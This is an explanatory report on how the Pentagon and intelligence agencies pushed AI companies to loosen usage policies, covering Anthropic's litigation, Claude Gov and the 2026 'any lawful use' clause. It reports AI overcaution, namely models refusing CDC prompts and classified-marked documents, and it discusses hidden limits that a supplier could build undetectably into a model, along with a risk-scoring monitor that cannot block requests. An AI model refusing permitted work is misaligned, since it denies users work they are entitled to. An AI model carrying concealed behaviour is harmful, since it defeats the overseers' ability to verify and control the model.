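# How defense and intelligence customers press AI companies to change their usage policies

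## Usage policies and their military customers

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, sell them subject to a usage policy, a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives examples from the policy for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Ordinary users may not use Claude to sell illegal drugs, traffic people, exploit software vulnerabilities, design weapons or watch people without their consent.

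Military and intelligence agencies want the same models, and several items on that list describe their daily work. A company that sells to them has to loosen its terms, alter its product or turn away some of their business. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has pushed hard for looser terms. In autumn 2025 it began asking Anthropic for what became known as an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's usage policy.

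Do defense buyers, then, reward AI companies for capability and fewer restrictions, or do they demand more reliability than consumers do?

### Two hypotheses

The permissiveness hypothesis is that defense customers want the most capable model on the loosest terms, and will move to a rival supplier to get it. If that is right, contracts would permit more uses over time, and more money would go to the companies that accept the wider terms. Models built for government would refuse fewer requests and have fewer filters. Testing would focus on what a model can do, and would seldom delay a purchase.

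The reliability hypothesis rests on the fact that a wrong answer in a military operation can kill people, while one given to a consumer usually wastes only a little time. Armed forces also have a long history of operational testing, in which the intended users try a system in realistic conditions before the service fields it widely. If that practice carries over to AI, one would expect contracts to contain error limits, acceptance criteria and a right to reject a new version. One would also expect government models to make measurably fewer mistakes than consumer ones, and testers independent of the program to be able to delay or stop a deployment and sometimes to do so.

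The hypotheses can both be true of different offices in the same department, and some evidence fits either. The main example is refusals, in which a model declines to do what a user asks because of its training or an added filter. A refusal disrupts the work of an analyst on a deadline much as a wrong answer does, so a buyer who cares only about reliability will also ask for fewer refusals. The informative cases are those where the two aims conflict because proving that a model is reliable would take time or rule out a use the buyer wants.

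On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's leaders met Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Anthropic held that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning use in weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. The supplier raised reliability and the buyer pointed to its competitors, as the permissiveness hypothesis predicts. But this was one exchange in a heated negotiation, and an official who is bargaining has reasons to play down a supplier's objection. The same order describes the Pentagon and outside cloud companies testing each new Claude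 model before operational use. Such testing favors the reliability hypothesis to the extent that a bad result can keep a model out of service.

### Three layers of restriction

Anthropic is the best-documented supplier, partly because its lawsuits against the government put sworn descriptions of its products on the public record. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic, which he runs, as the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on the government's later exclusion of Anthropic, but they agree that the company restricts Claude through the model's training, filters that run alongside the model, and the usage policy.

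Before releasing a model, Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions more reliably, a process that developers call alignment. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a document of general principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The resulting behavior is part of the model, so it persists even on a classified network that the company cannot reach. Training is imprecise, however, because a developer can make a model more cautious about weapons but cannot list in advance every request it will then decline.

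Filters are separate software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. Filters work only where someone runs them, and only people with access to their output can use it.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, customers promise not to use Claude for certain applications, which Anthropic describes as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready." Signing does not change the software. If a customer breaks the promise, Anthropic has to find out and then use the ordinary remedies for a contract dispute, such as complaining, suing or ending the supply.

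The district court stressed that the usage policy for Pentagon work is a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The D.C. Circuit stressed Claude's training, noting that restrictions encoded in the model had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. Both statements can be correct, because the usage policy is separate from the restrictions trained into the model.

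### What changes in Claude Gov

Anthropic supplies national security users with Claude Gov, a variant of its commercial models with different safeguards. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025, and Anthropic announced it publicly that June.

In the training, the main difference is that the model refuses less. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four improvements, which the company says it based on direct feedback from government customers:

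- better handling of classified material, because the models "refuse less" when they meet it
- a better grasp of intelligence and defense documents
- greater proficiency in languages and dialects that matter to national security
- better interpretation of cybersecurity data

The commercial version may refuse to work with a document simply because it has classification markings, which makes it a poor tool for an office where most documents have them. Anthropic's complaint also lists military operations and threat analysis among the kinds of work that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse. The company says its government models went through the same safety testing as its other models.

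The list suggests that customers wanted permissiveness more than reliability. Three items concern capability and one concerns refusals, and none is an error rate or a promise of steadier performance. However, a product announcement is weak evidence of what customers asked for in private, and a better grasp of intelligence documents would presumably also reduce mistakes.

The filters change more sharply. A filter on the commercial product can stop a user in the middle of a task, while Claude Gov runs with a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt a user sends. According to the district court, the monitor cannot block a request or affect how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Only the customer or its contractors can act on them.

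Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work is also looser. As of January 2026, it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, none of which ordinary customers could assume was allowed. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. Since the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, those prohibitions depend on the Pentagon keeping its word and on whatever the model has been trained to refuse.

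A central dispute in the litigation was how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic says that once Claude is running in a secure government system, company staff cannot log in, alter the model or shut it down, and that the company can influence the model's operation "only prior to operational deployment." Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, claimed in a sworn declaration that Anthropic could affect how its models function both before and after delivery. The district court found Anthropic's evidence unrebutted. It wrote that a deployed model is static and cannot change or degrade by itself, and that Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software but has to train a new model to replace it entirely.

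That finding leaves open the period before delivery, when a supplier does have influence over the model. Courthouse News reported that at the appeal hearing in May 2026, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, described what remained of the government's theory as a worry that Anthropic might one day build limits into Claude that the defense secretary could not detect. Dunbar offered this as a reason to think the government had overreacted. Still, a buyer of any frontier model has to trust that the supplier has not built in such limits, because tests can sample a model's behavior but cannot cover every possible request.

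### How a model reaches a military user

A Pentagon office can get a frontier model directly from the developer, through a cloud provider, or through a defense integrator (a contractor that builds other companies' models into systems for military users). The route affects which parties have agreements with each other and what each has agreed to.

Anthropic did not sign its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until July 2025. The agreement was for two years and up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones with the same ceiling. Under Anthropic's agreement, the company would work out possible uses with the Pentagon and eventually design a prototype, rather than supply a finished service in bulk. The government is itself the contracting party in a direct agreement, so any usage policy in the agreement binds it directly.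 Anthropic says it has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy.

The older route is through cloud providers. In 2024 Anthropic made two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that meets government security standards, and in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Agencies there rent computing and model access together. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes service agreements adapted to governments' legal powers, with exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies", so the policy plainly applies to the agency using the model. The announcement leaves open whether the agency accepts those terms from Anthropic or from Amazon.

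Most of the friction has come from the integrator route. In November 2024, Anthropic joined with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data analytics company with a large defense business, to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The routes overlap here because Palantir provides the system the user sees and Amazon provides the underlying computing. The Pentagon adopted Claude Gov in March 2025 through similar partner platforms.

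When a model is supplied through an integrator, the integrator accepts the usage policy. The district court referred to the policy "to which DoW platform partners agreed", and Michael, in the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic, referred to the terms in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor." (A prime contractor holds the main contract with the government and hires other companies to work under it.) Anthropic, however, says that the Pentagon itself "operated subject to a Usage Policy" when it used the partner platforms. Both descriptions can be true if the integrator included the limits in its own contract with the Pentagon. Even then, Anthropic's ordinary remedy for a breach would be against the integrator, which would then have to confront its largest customer.

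The chain also creates a problem for the Pentagon, because its freedom to use a tool in the field depends on an agreement that two private companies negotiated. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The court thought this dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. This helps explain why the department wanted to remove a limit that nobody could enforce technically, and why its proposed wording covered contractors and subcontractors as well as itself. Contractors that depend on government work try not to breach their agreements, so a clause can restrain them even without software to enforce it.

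### Changing the contract and changing the model

An AI company under pressure from a customer can change which uses it permits or how its model behaves. People arguing publicly about "guardrails" often don't distinguish between the two.

In 2024, Anthropic made contractual exceptions that allowed selected agencies to use its existing commercial Claude models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. Its public policy still provides for such exceptions. The clause, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if the remaining safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Much of the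 later dispute was about who makes that judgment, because an "any lawful use" clause takes it away from the supplier.

Anthropic trained the Claude Gov model to refuse less, and further contract changes followed. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a plan to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations with a human involved. These customers had previously used Claude for tasks like analyzing threats.

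Either change can occur without the other, and the mismatch causes problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Nobody had accused the agency of wanting to do anything improper, but the product was built for the general public, and a permissive contract alone would not have stopped the refusals.

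The distinction also separates the two sides' legal arguments. Anthropic contended that the Pentagon never explained how a switch to "all lawful uses" would reduce the technical risks it cited, such as the opacity of the model. A saboteur would be as dangerous under either wording. The D.C. Circuit's opinion suggests the reply that contract and model are connected because the same company writes both. Anthropic encodes its preferences in Claude, so its refusal to sign gives the buyer some evidence of how a future model might behave. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, treats restrictions in model behavior and in service terms as a single problem for the buyer. It proposes that the state own the software layer that routes requests and sets limits, so that it can swap one supplier's model for another's.

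A company's contract terms are only loosely connected to how its model behaves. A company can give up every contractual limit and still deliver a model that declines certain requests, either because it chose to keep those refusals or because training produced them by accident. It can also keep its contractual limits but deliver a model that would do what they forbid if asked. Lawyers can redraft a clause in a day, while a new model has to be trained and then go through the government's tests again. Contract terms become public through court filings, leaks and company statements. People can detect a change in a government model's behavior only by running prompts through it, and Anthropic limits access to Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments.

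## How AI companies relaxed their military-use rules in 2024 and 2025

In September 2017, Google took on a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work the following April, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. On June 7, 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

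Google kept its other military customers and promised to continue working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene (2018), who ran Google Cloud, wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would honor the Maven contract but not seek follow-on work. Palantir took up the project (Fortune, 2024), so Google lost some business but the program continued.

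By late 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had published rules that barred at least some military uses of their models. All four companies loosened their rules between January 2024 and February 2025.

### OpenAI removes its ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version OpenAI posted that day prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and still banned using it to "develop or use weapons", but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) made it widely known two days later.

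OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the new policy by saying the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. A few days later, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the policy was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions." On January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company was working with the Pentagon on AI tools, including open-source cybersecurity software, according to NBC San Diego.

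There was a reasonable case for narrowing OpenAI's old rule, but the company could have done so by exempting office work and cybersecurity by name. Read literally, the old rule prohibited a soldier from using ChatGPT to fill in a procurement form, and custom chatbots found by The Intercept suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who had co-written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new text emphasized legality over safety. Khlaaf pointed out that much of what armed forces do is lawful, including developing weapons.

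The remaining bans were substantial on paper. Felix said the company barred any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* carried a fuller company statement that also ruled out surveillance of communications. But Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

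Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, while OpenAI still banned military use, according to Gizmodo. Microsoft confirmed that it had opened the service to the US government that year and said that its own terms governed the service. A customer could therefore use the models through a distributor whose terms did not include OpenAI's military ban.

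### Anthropic writes exceptions for governments

Anthropic's published rules restricted particular uses but did not exclude military customers as such. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15 of that year, prohibited designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also prohibited businesses from tracking or targeting people covertly, and listed facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples.

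Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced that document on June 6, 2024, and introduced the clause on tailored contracts for government customers. Several rules became stricter for everyone else. Anthropic extended the ban on battlefield management from businesses to all users and added a ban on picking out content for a government to censor. It also added "produce" and "modify" to the list of forbidden weapons activities but dropped "utilize", though it still described the ban as covering the "design or use of weapons".

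Anthropic announced the first exceptions to its general usage policy, for foreign intelligence analysis, when Claude launched in Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies. The general policy forbids tracking a person's location or communications without consent, which would make an intelligence analyst's work difficult. Anthropic argued that early warning of military activity could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict.

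Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its framework for matching precautions to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The exceptions would not automatically extend to a more capable model that Anthropic later placed at a higher level. Agencies that received exceptions still had to follow the rest of the general policy, including the weapons ban.

### Meta opens Llama to US agencies

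Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as work covered by US arms export rules. In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors.

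Clegg named 14 partner companies, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Microsoft. Oracle, for example, was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organizations, was adapting Llama for work closer to combat, helping national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

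Meta exempted the US government and its suppliers but left the general ban unchanged for other users. The ban was still on Meta's website in August 2026, and ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, records it in the 2025 terms for Llama 4. Clegg's post made governments responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully, and referred to a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and many allies had supported. It did not list any uses that US agencies had to avoid.

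Clegg's stated reasons were American security, prosperity and technological leadership. Clegg argued that China and other rivals were investing heavily in open models, and that the world was likely to adopt a common open standard, which ought to be American. Meta also had a commercial interest in that outcome. Fortune (2024) observed that Llama did not meet the definition of open-source AI recently issued by the Open Source Initiative, which oversees the term. In Fortune's view, this was probably why Clegg emphasized the role of Llama's national security users in setting "open source standards".

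Around the same time, evidence emerged that Meta's ban had not stopped the people it might most want to stop. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* summarized a Reuters investigation, which found that Chinese researchers with close ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama 2, an older model, into a chatbot for analyzing military data and helping with operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited this, but a company cannot easily withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. Such a ban mainly restrains organizations that worry about breaching a license, including American defense contractors. Meta therefore had a reason to exempt the contractors even if no US official had asked it to.

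### Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its list of applications it would not pursue with three broad tenets, which it called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also committed to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", which it said would keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

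In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that governments and international bodies had developed common standards for it. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. They called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

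The post did not mention that Google had deleted its pledges. In a letter published by his office, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized this omission and called Google's language about pursuing AI responsibly vague.

Google kept parts of its 2018 approach. It still promised to weigh benefits against risks where a technology might cause harm, and it still considered whether a customer wanted custom development or a widely available tool. It also remained committed to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and its individual products kept their own terms, with prohibitions such as illegal use. But the revised principles no longer ruled out any category of weapon or surveillance. Google could now decide on weapons contracts case by case, whereas the 2018 pledge would have required it to refuse them.

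### What the companies sold

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon that covered Claude 3 and 3.5. Users worked with Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret. Few companies have that accreditation. A developer without it can spend a long time getting its own systems approved or sell through a company that already has it. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) said that companies familiar with public-sector contracting had an advantage as agencies hurried to adopt AI.

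In the press release, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the case for Claude by citing an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. The companies did not say how often the agents made mistakes. This is only marketing, but it suggests the sellers expected speed to impress defense buyers.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, to improve systems that defend against hostile drones. OpenAI's policy still forbade users to "develop or use weapons". A system that brings down drones is arguably a weapon, even if it is aimed at machines, so whether the partnership complied depended largely on how OpenAI interpreted its rule. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, had anticipated the difficulty in January, when The Intercept asked about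 the policy change. Suchman said that a company could support military operations while avoiding "weapons development narrowly defined", but that it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it.

The Pentagon's direct agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in the summer of 2025. They covered prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and what the Pentagon calls "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon may have paid less.

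The table sets the rule changes beside the military business that each company was doing.

| Date | Company | Change to the rules | Military business |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Declines follow-on work for Project Maven |
| 2023 | OpenAI | None; "military and warfare" ban in force | Pentagon reportedly tests its models through Microsoft |
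| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes the "military and warfare" ban; keeps the weapons ban | Confirms cybersecurity work with the Pentagon |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allows tailored contracts for governments; keeps the weapons ban | Offers Claude in Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies |
| November 2024 | Meta | Exempts US national security agencies and contractors; keeps the military ban for others | Provides Llama through 14 partners |
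| November 2024 | Anthropic | None | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | None | Partnership with Anduril |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes its weapons and surveillance pledges | None announced with the change |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | None | Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each |

### Did the customer cause the changes?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed their rules before they received their 2025 awards, as one would expect if they were trying to make sales possible. We can't tell from the timing who initiated the changes, because a company would change its rules first whether it wanted to enter the market or a customer had asked for new terms.

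The link between a policy change and a customer is clearest at OpenAI. The company was already planning work with DARPA and said the new policy would make such discussions possible. If Wired's sources are right, the Pentagon had also been trying the models for months. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, published a week after the change, noted that the new policy could open the "lucrative" defense technology market to OpenAI, and that the military could now use the company's models for work such as data analysis and coding.

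Anthropic introduced the exceptions and the product for intelligence agencies at the same time. The company said that it had been considering the needs of government users, which at least implies that it knew what they wanted. Google received its award about five months after it removed the pledges, and nothing it published connects the two. Google had already been rebuilding its relationship with the Pentagon for years. Markey's letter cites a November 2021 Wired article headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon".

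Meta's change is the hardest to explain by sales, because the company offers Llama for free and its partners stood to earn most of the money from government work. Meta could still benefit if Llama became a standard. Demand from contractors probably had some influence, since Clegg's post described several projects already under way.

None of the four companies said, when explaining its change, that the Pentagon had asked for different wording. There is also evidence that AI companies wanted defense work before these changes. For a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, even though its contracting rules were among the largest obstacles to working with it.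 The thesis covers AI companies of all sizes and predates most of the frontier developers' usage policies, so it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Pentagon doubted whether the technology was ready. In November 2023, two months before OpenAI dropped its ban, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that most available language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles." Some military leaders also worried about factual errors and the security of classified data. The reliability hypothesis predicts these concerns. Yet the four companies justified their new rules by talking about clarity, government missions and national competition, not by presenting evidence that their models had become more accurate.

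#### Politics, China and competitors

A change of administration explains little of this. OpenAI acted in January 2024 and Anthropic in June, when Joe Biden was president and the next election was undecided. Meta's announcement also came before the result. Anthropic and Palantir published theirs two days after the vote, but Claude had been available in Palantir's system since earlier that month, so the companies must have begun the work before then. Only Google's revision followed Donald Trump's return to office. Fortune (2025) noted that it came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the inauguration. The timing suggests a connection, but the new administration may simply have made it easier for Google to make a change it already wanted.

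Rivalry with China has better support as an explanation, at least for Meta and Google. Clegg named China directly, and Manyika and Hassabis wrote of a competition for leadership in a difficult geopolitical setting. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this reason for their 2024 changes. The argument is also hard to separate from the commercial one, because a company may supply the Pentagon out of a belief that the United States must stay ahead of China, or talk about China because it wants the Pentagon's business. Either way, the rivalry would affect a usage policy mainly by making defense agencies seem like customers that a responsible company should serve.

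Competition between AI companies fits the dates well. OpenAI moved first, and Anthropic followed within five months. Meta's announcement and the Palantir partnership came in the same week, and OpenAI joined Anduril a month later. Google, which had the oldest and most explicit pledge, was the last to change. It had also learned from Maven that another supplier would take work it declined. Because the companies were competing for defense business, the customer could also have caused the changes. A large buyer can influence several suppliers through competition without making a demand of any of them.

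The prospect of defense work was probably a major cause of the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a contributing one at Google and Meta. That supports part of the permissiveness hypothesis, since the companies permitted more uses as they pursued military customers. The 2025 awards fit it less well. When Anthropic received its award, it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and it says its Pentagon contracts have never included either use. Google had abandoned its categorical pledges five months earlier. The Pentagon set the same ceiling for both companies' awards, so if it was rewarding looser rules in mid-2025, it did not do so with larger awards.

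Direct requests for looser terms are easier to document from late 2025 on, after all of these changes. The Pentagon began asking Anthropic for an "any lawful use" clause in autumn 2025. In early 2026 it proposed that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates", in a contract document that The Intercept later obtained. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

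OpenAI has since moved toward Anthropic's 2024 approach of keeping a strict public rule and approving exceptions to it. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, customers may not use its services for national security or intelligence purposes without the company's review and approval. The policy also prohibits using the services to develop, buy or use conventional weapons. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of these restrictions case by case, so the public policy alone is not enough to determine what a military customer may do.

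## What the Pentagon has demanded in AI contracts since January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the demand that Pentagon negotiators had been making of Anthropic into a department-wide one. He did so in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of it is about adopting AI faster, through projects such as GenAI.mil, a portal that is supposed to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. It also sets rules for which models the Pentagon should buy and on what terms.

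| Purchasing rule | Official responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Field the latest models within 30 days of public release | Chief Digital and AI Office | None given |
| Set benchmarks for model "objectivity" | Chief Digital and AI Office | April 9, 2026 |
| Fund or retire AI systems according to usage and mission impact | Chief Digital and AI Office | None given |
| Require interfaces that let other companies replace a component | Program managers | None given |
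| Put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | July 8, 2026 |

The rules bind Pentagon officials, so they apply to an AI company only when a contracting officer writes them into a solicitation or contract. Hegseth called both the 30-day rule and objectivity a "primary procurement criterion" but did not say how much weight either would have. He set no criterion for error rates on military tasks.

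### New models within 30 days

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a delivery schedule with AI companies. To score well, a company has to prepare its government release alongside its commercial one, with hosting at the right classification levels and staff who can take each update through the Pentagon's security approvals. Companies don't control all of the delay, so Hegseth also ordered officials to remove obstacles to fast fielding, including test and evaluation requirements.

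The 30-day rule favors companies that ship the same model to everyone. A company that trains a separate government version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, has extra work to finish in the same month. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warned contractors that they might need "a bifurcated product strategy", with one product for the Pentagon and another for everyone else. That would make it easier to meet the Pentagon's other demands, but the company would have to develop both products in parallel to meet the deadline.

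The Pentagon has been slow to add new models to its own systems. On January 12, Hegseth announced that its networks, including classified ones, would offer Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Grok and ChatGPT did not join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil until August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Adding a product for the first time probably takes longer than updating an existing one, so this isn't a direct test of the 30-day rule. Still, the Pentagon will struggle to mark down a bidder for taking six weeks when it took more than seven months to add Grok.

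### Objectivity

Hegseth prohibited models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts." To do well on this criterion, a company has to find and correct political slants in its model's answers and be able to show a buyer that it has done so.

Testers can check a model's answer about a missile's range against a known figure, but many military questions have no known answer. A commentary in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. An analyst may not learn for months whether an assessment of intentions was right, and a benchmark built from questions with agreed answers would not test most of that work.

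President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write those principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists the minimum a supplier must provide, including its acceptable use policy and the "cards" that document a model, system or dataset. A company therefore has to show the Pentagon its usage policy even if it has agreed that the policy will not limit lawful military work.

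On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who oversees Pentagon contracting policy, sent buyers templates for applying these principles. The templates include wording for solicitations and final contracts, which each office can adapt to the risk of what it is buying (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). According to the guidance, a company further from the original developer, such as an integrator, will usually have less information to give.

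The objectivity rule gives some support to the reliability hypothesis. Trump's order also requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which is what an intelligence analyst would want. A model that invented facts would presumably do badly on a fair benchmark of truthfulness. But a truthful and politically neutral model could still misread a radar image or fail to follow all of a long set of instructions.

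### Funding by usage

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help with missions. Decisions about which systems to fund or retire would rest "principally" on these measures. A supplier would therefore want staff to use its product every day, so it would try to make the product fast, easy to use and unlikely to refuse requests. On a portal with several models, a user who gets a refusal can put the same question to a competitor's model.

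Usage figures would also tend to fall when a tool keeps making obvious mistakes, because people abandon it, but they would not fall because of convincing errors that nobody notices. The measure of mission impact could reveal such errors if offices compare outcomes with and without the tool, but counting prompts is much easier.

Hegseth also wanted program managers to insist on documented interfaces, so that another company could replace part of a system without the main contractor's help. A supplier that complies becomes easier to replace, so its best protection is to keep its model popular and current.

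### The "any lawful use" clause

In the same memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The standard clause was to go into any Pentagon contract for AI services. Because the clause is a condition of the contract, a bidder that rejects it can't compensate with a good score elsewhere.

The company can keep its public usage policy for other customers and agree separately that the policy's prohibitions will not apply to lawful Pentagon work. An integrator has more difficulty because it cannot promise that the Pentagon may use a model for any lawful purpose if it licenses that model on narrower terms. It must get the developer's consent or build on a different model, so the clause puts pressure on developers that have no direct contract with the Pentagon. Holland & Knight also advised companies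 to check the clause against their commitments to other customers and their safety obligations.

Hegseth's phrase "models free from usage policy constraints" could refer to contract terms alone or also to the model's behavior. On the narrow reading, a company complies by dropping its contractual restrictions on use, even if the model still refuses some lawful requests. On the broader reading, it would also have to remove refusals that it trained into the model to reflect its policy.

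The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, drafted a clause that barred suppliers from letting content moderation or guardrails block lawful government tasks. The clause did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, the numerical values it learns in training, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. A supplier could apparently have complied by switching off its filters and leaving trained refusals in place. Hegseth's memorandum has no equivalent exception.

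### What "lawful" leaves open

Under this kind of clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers are normally the first to decide whether a proposed use is lawful, often based on classified facts that the supplier cannot see. A definition in the contract would help, but Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* pointed out that GSA's draft license for "any lawful Government purpose" did not include one. Whether a use is lawful can be especially hard to predict for surveillance, where the law depends on whose data it is and how the government obtained it.

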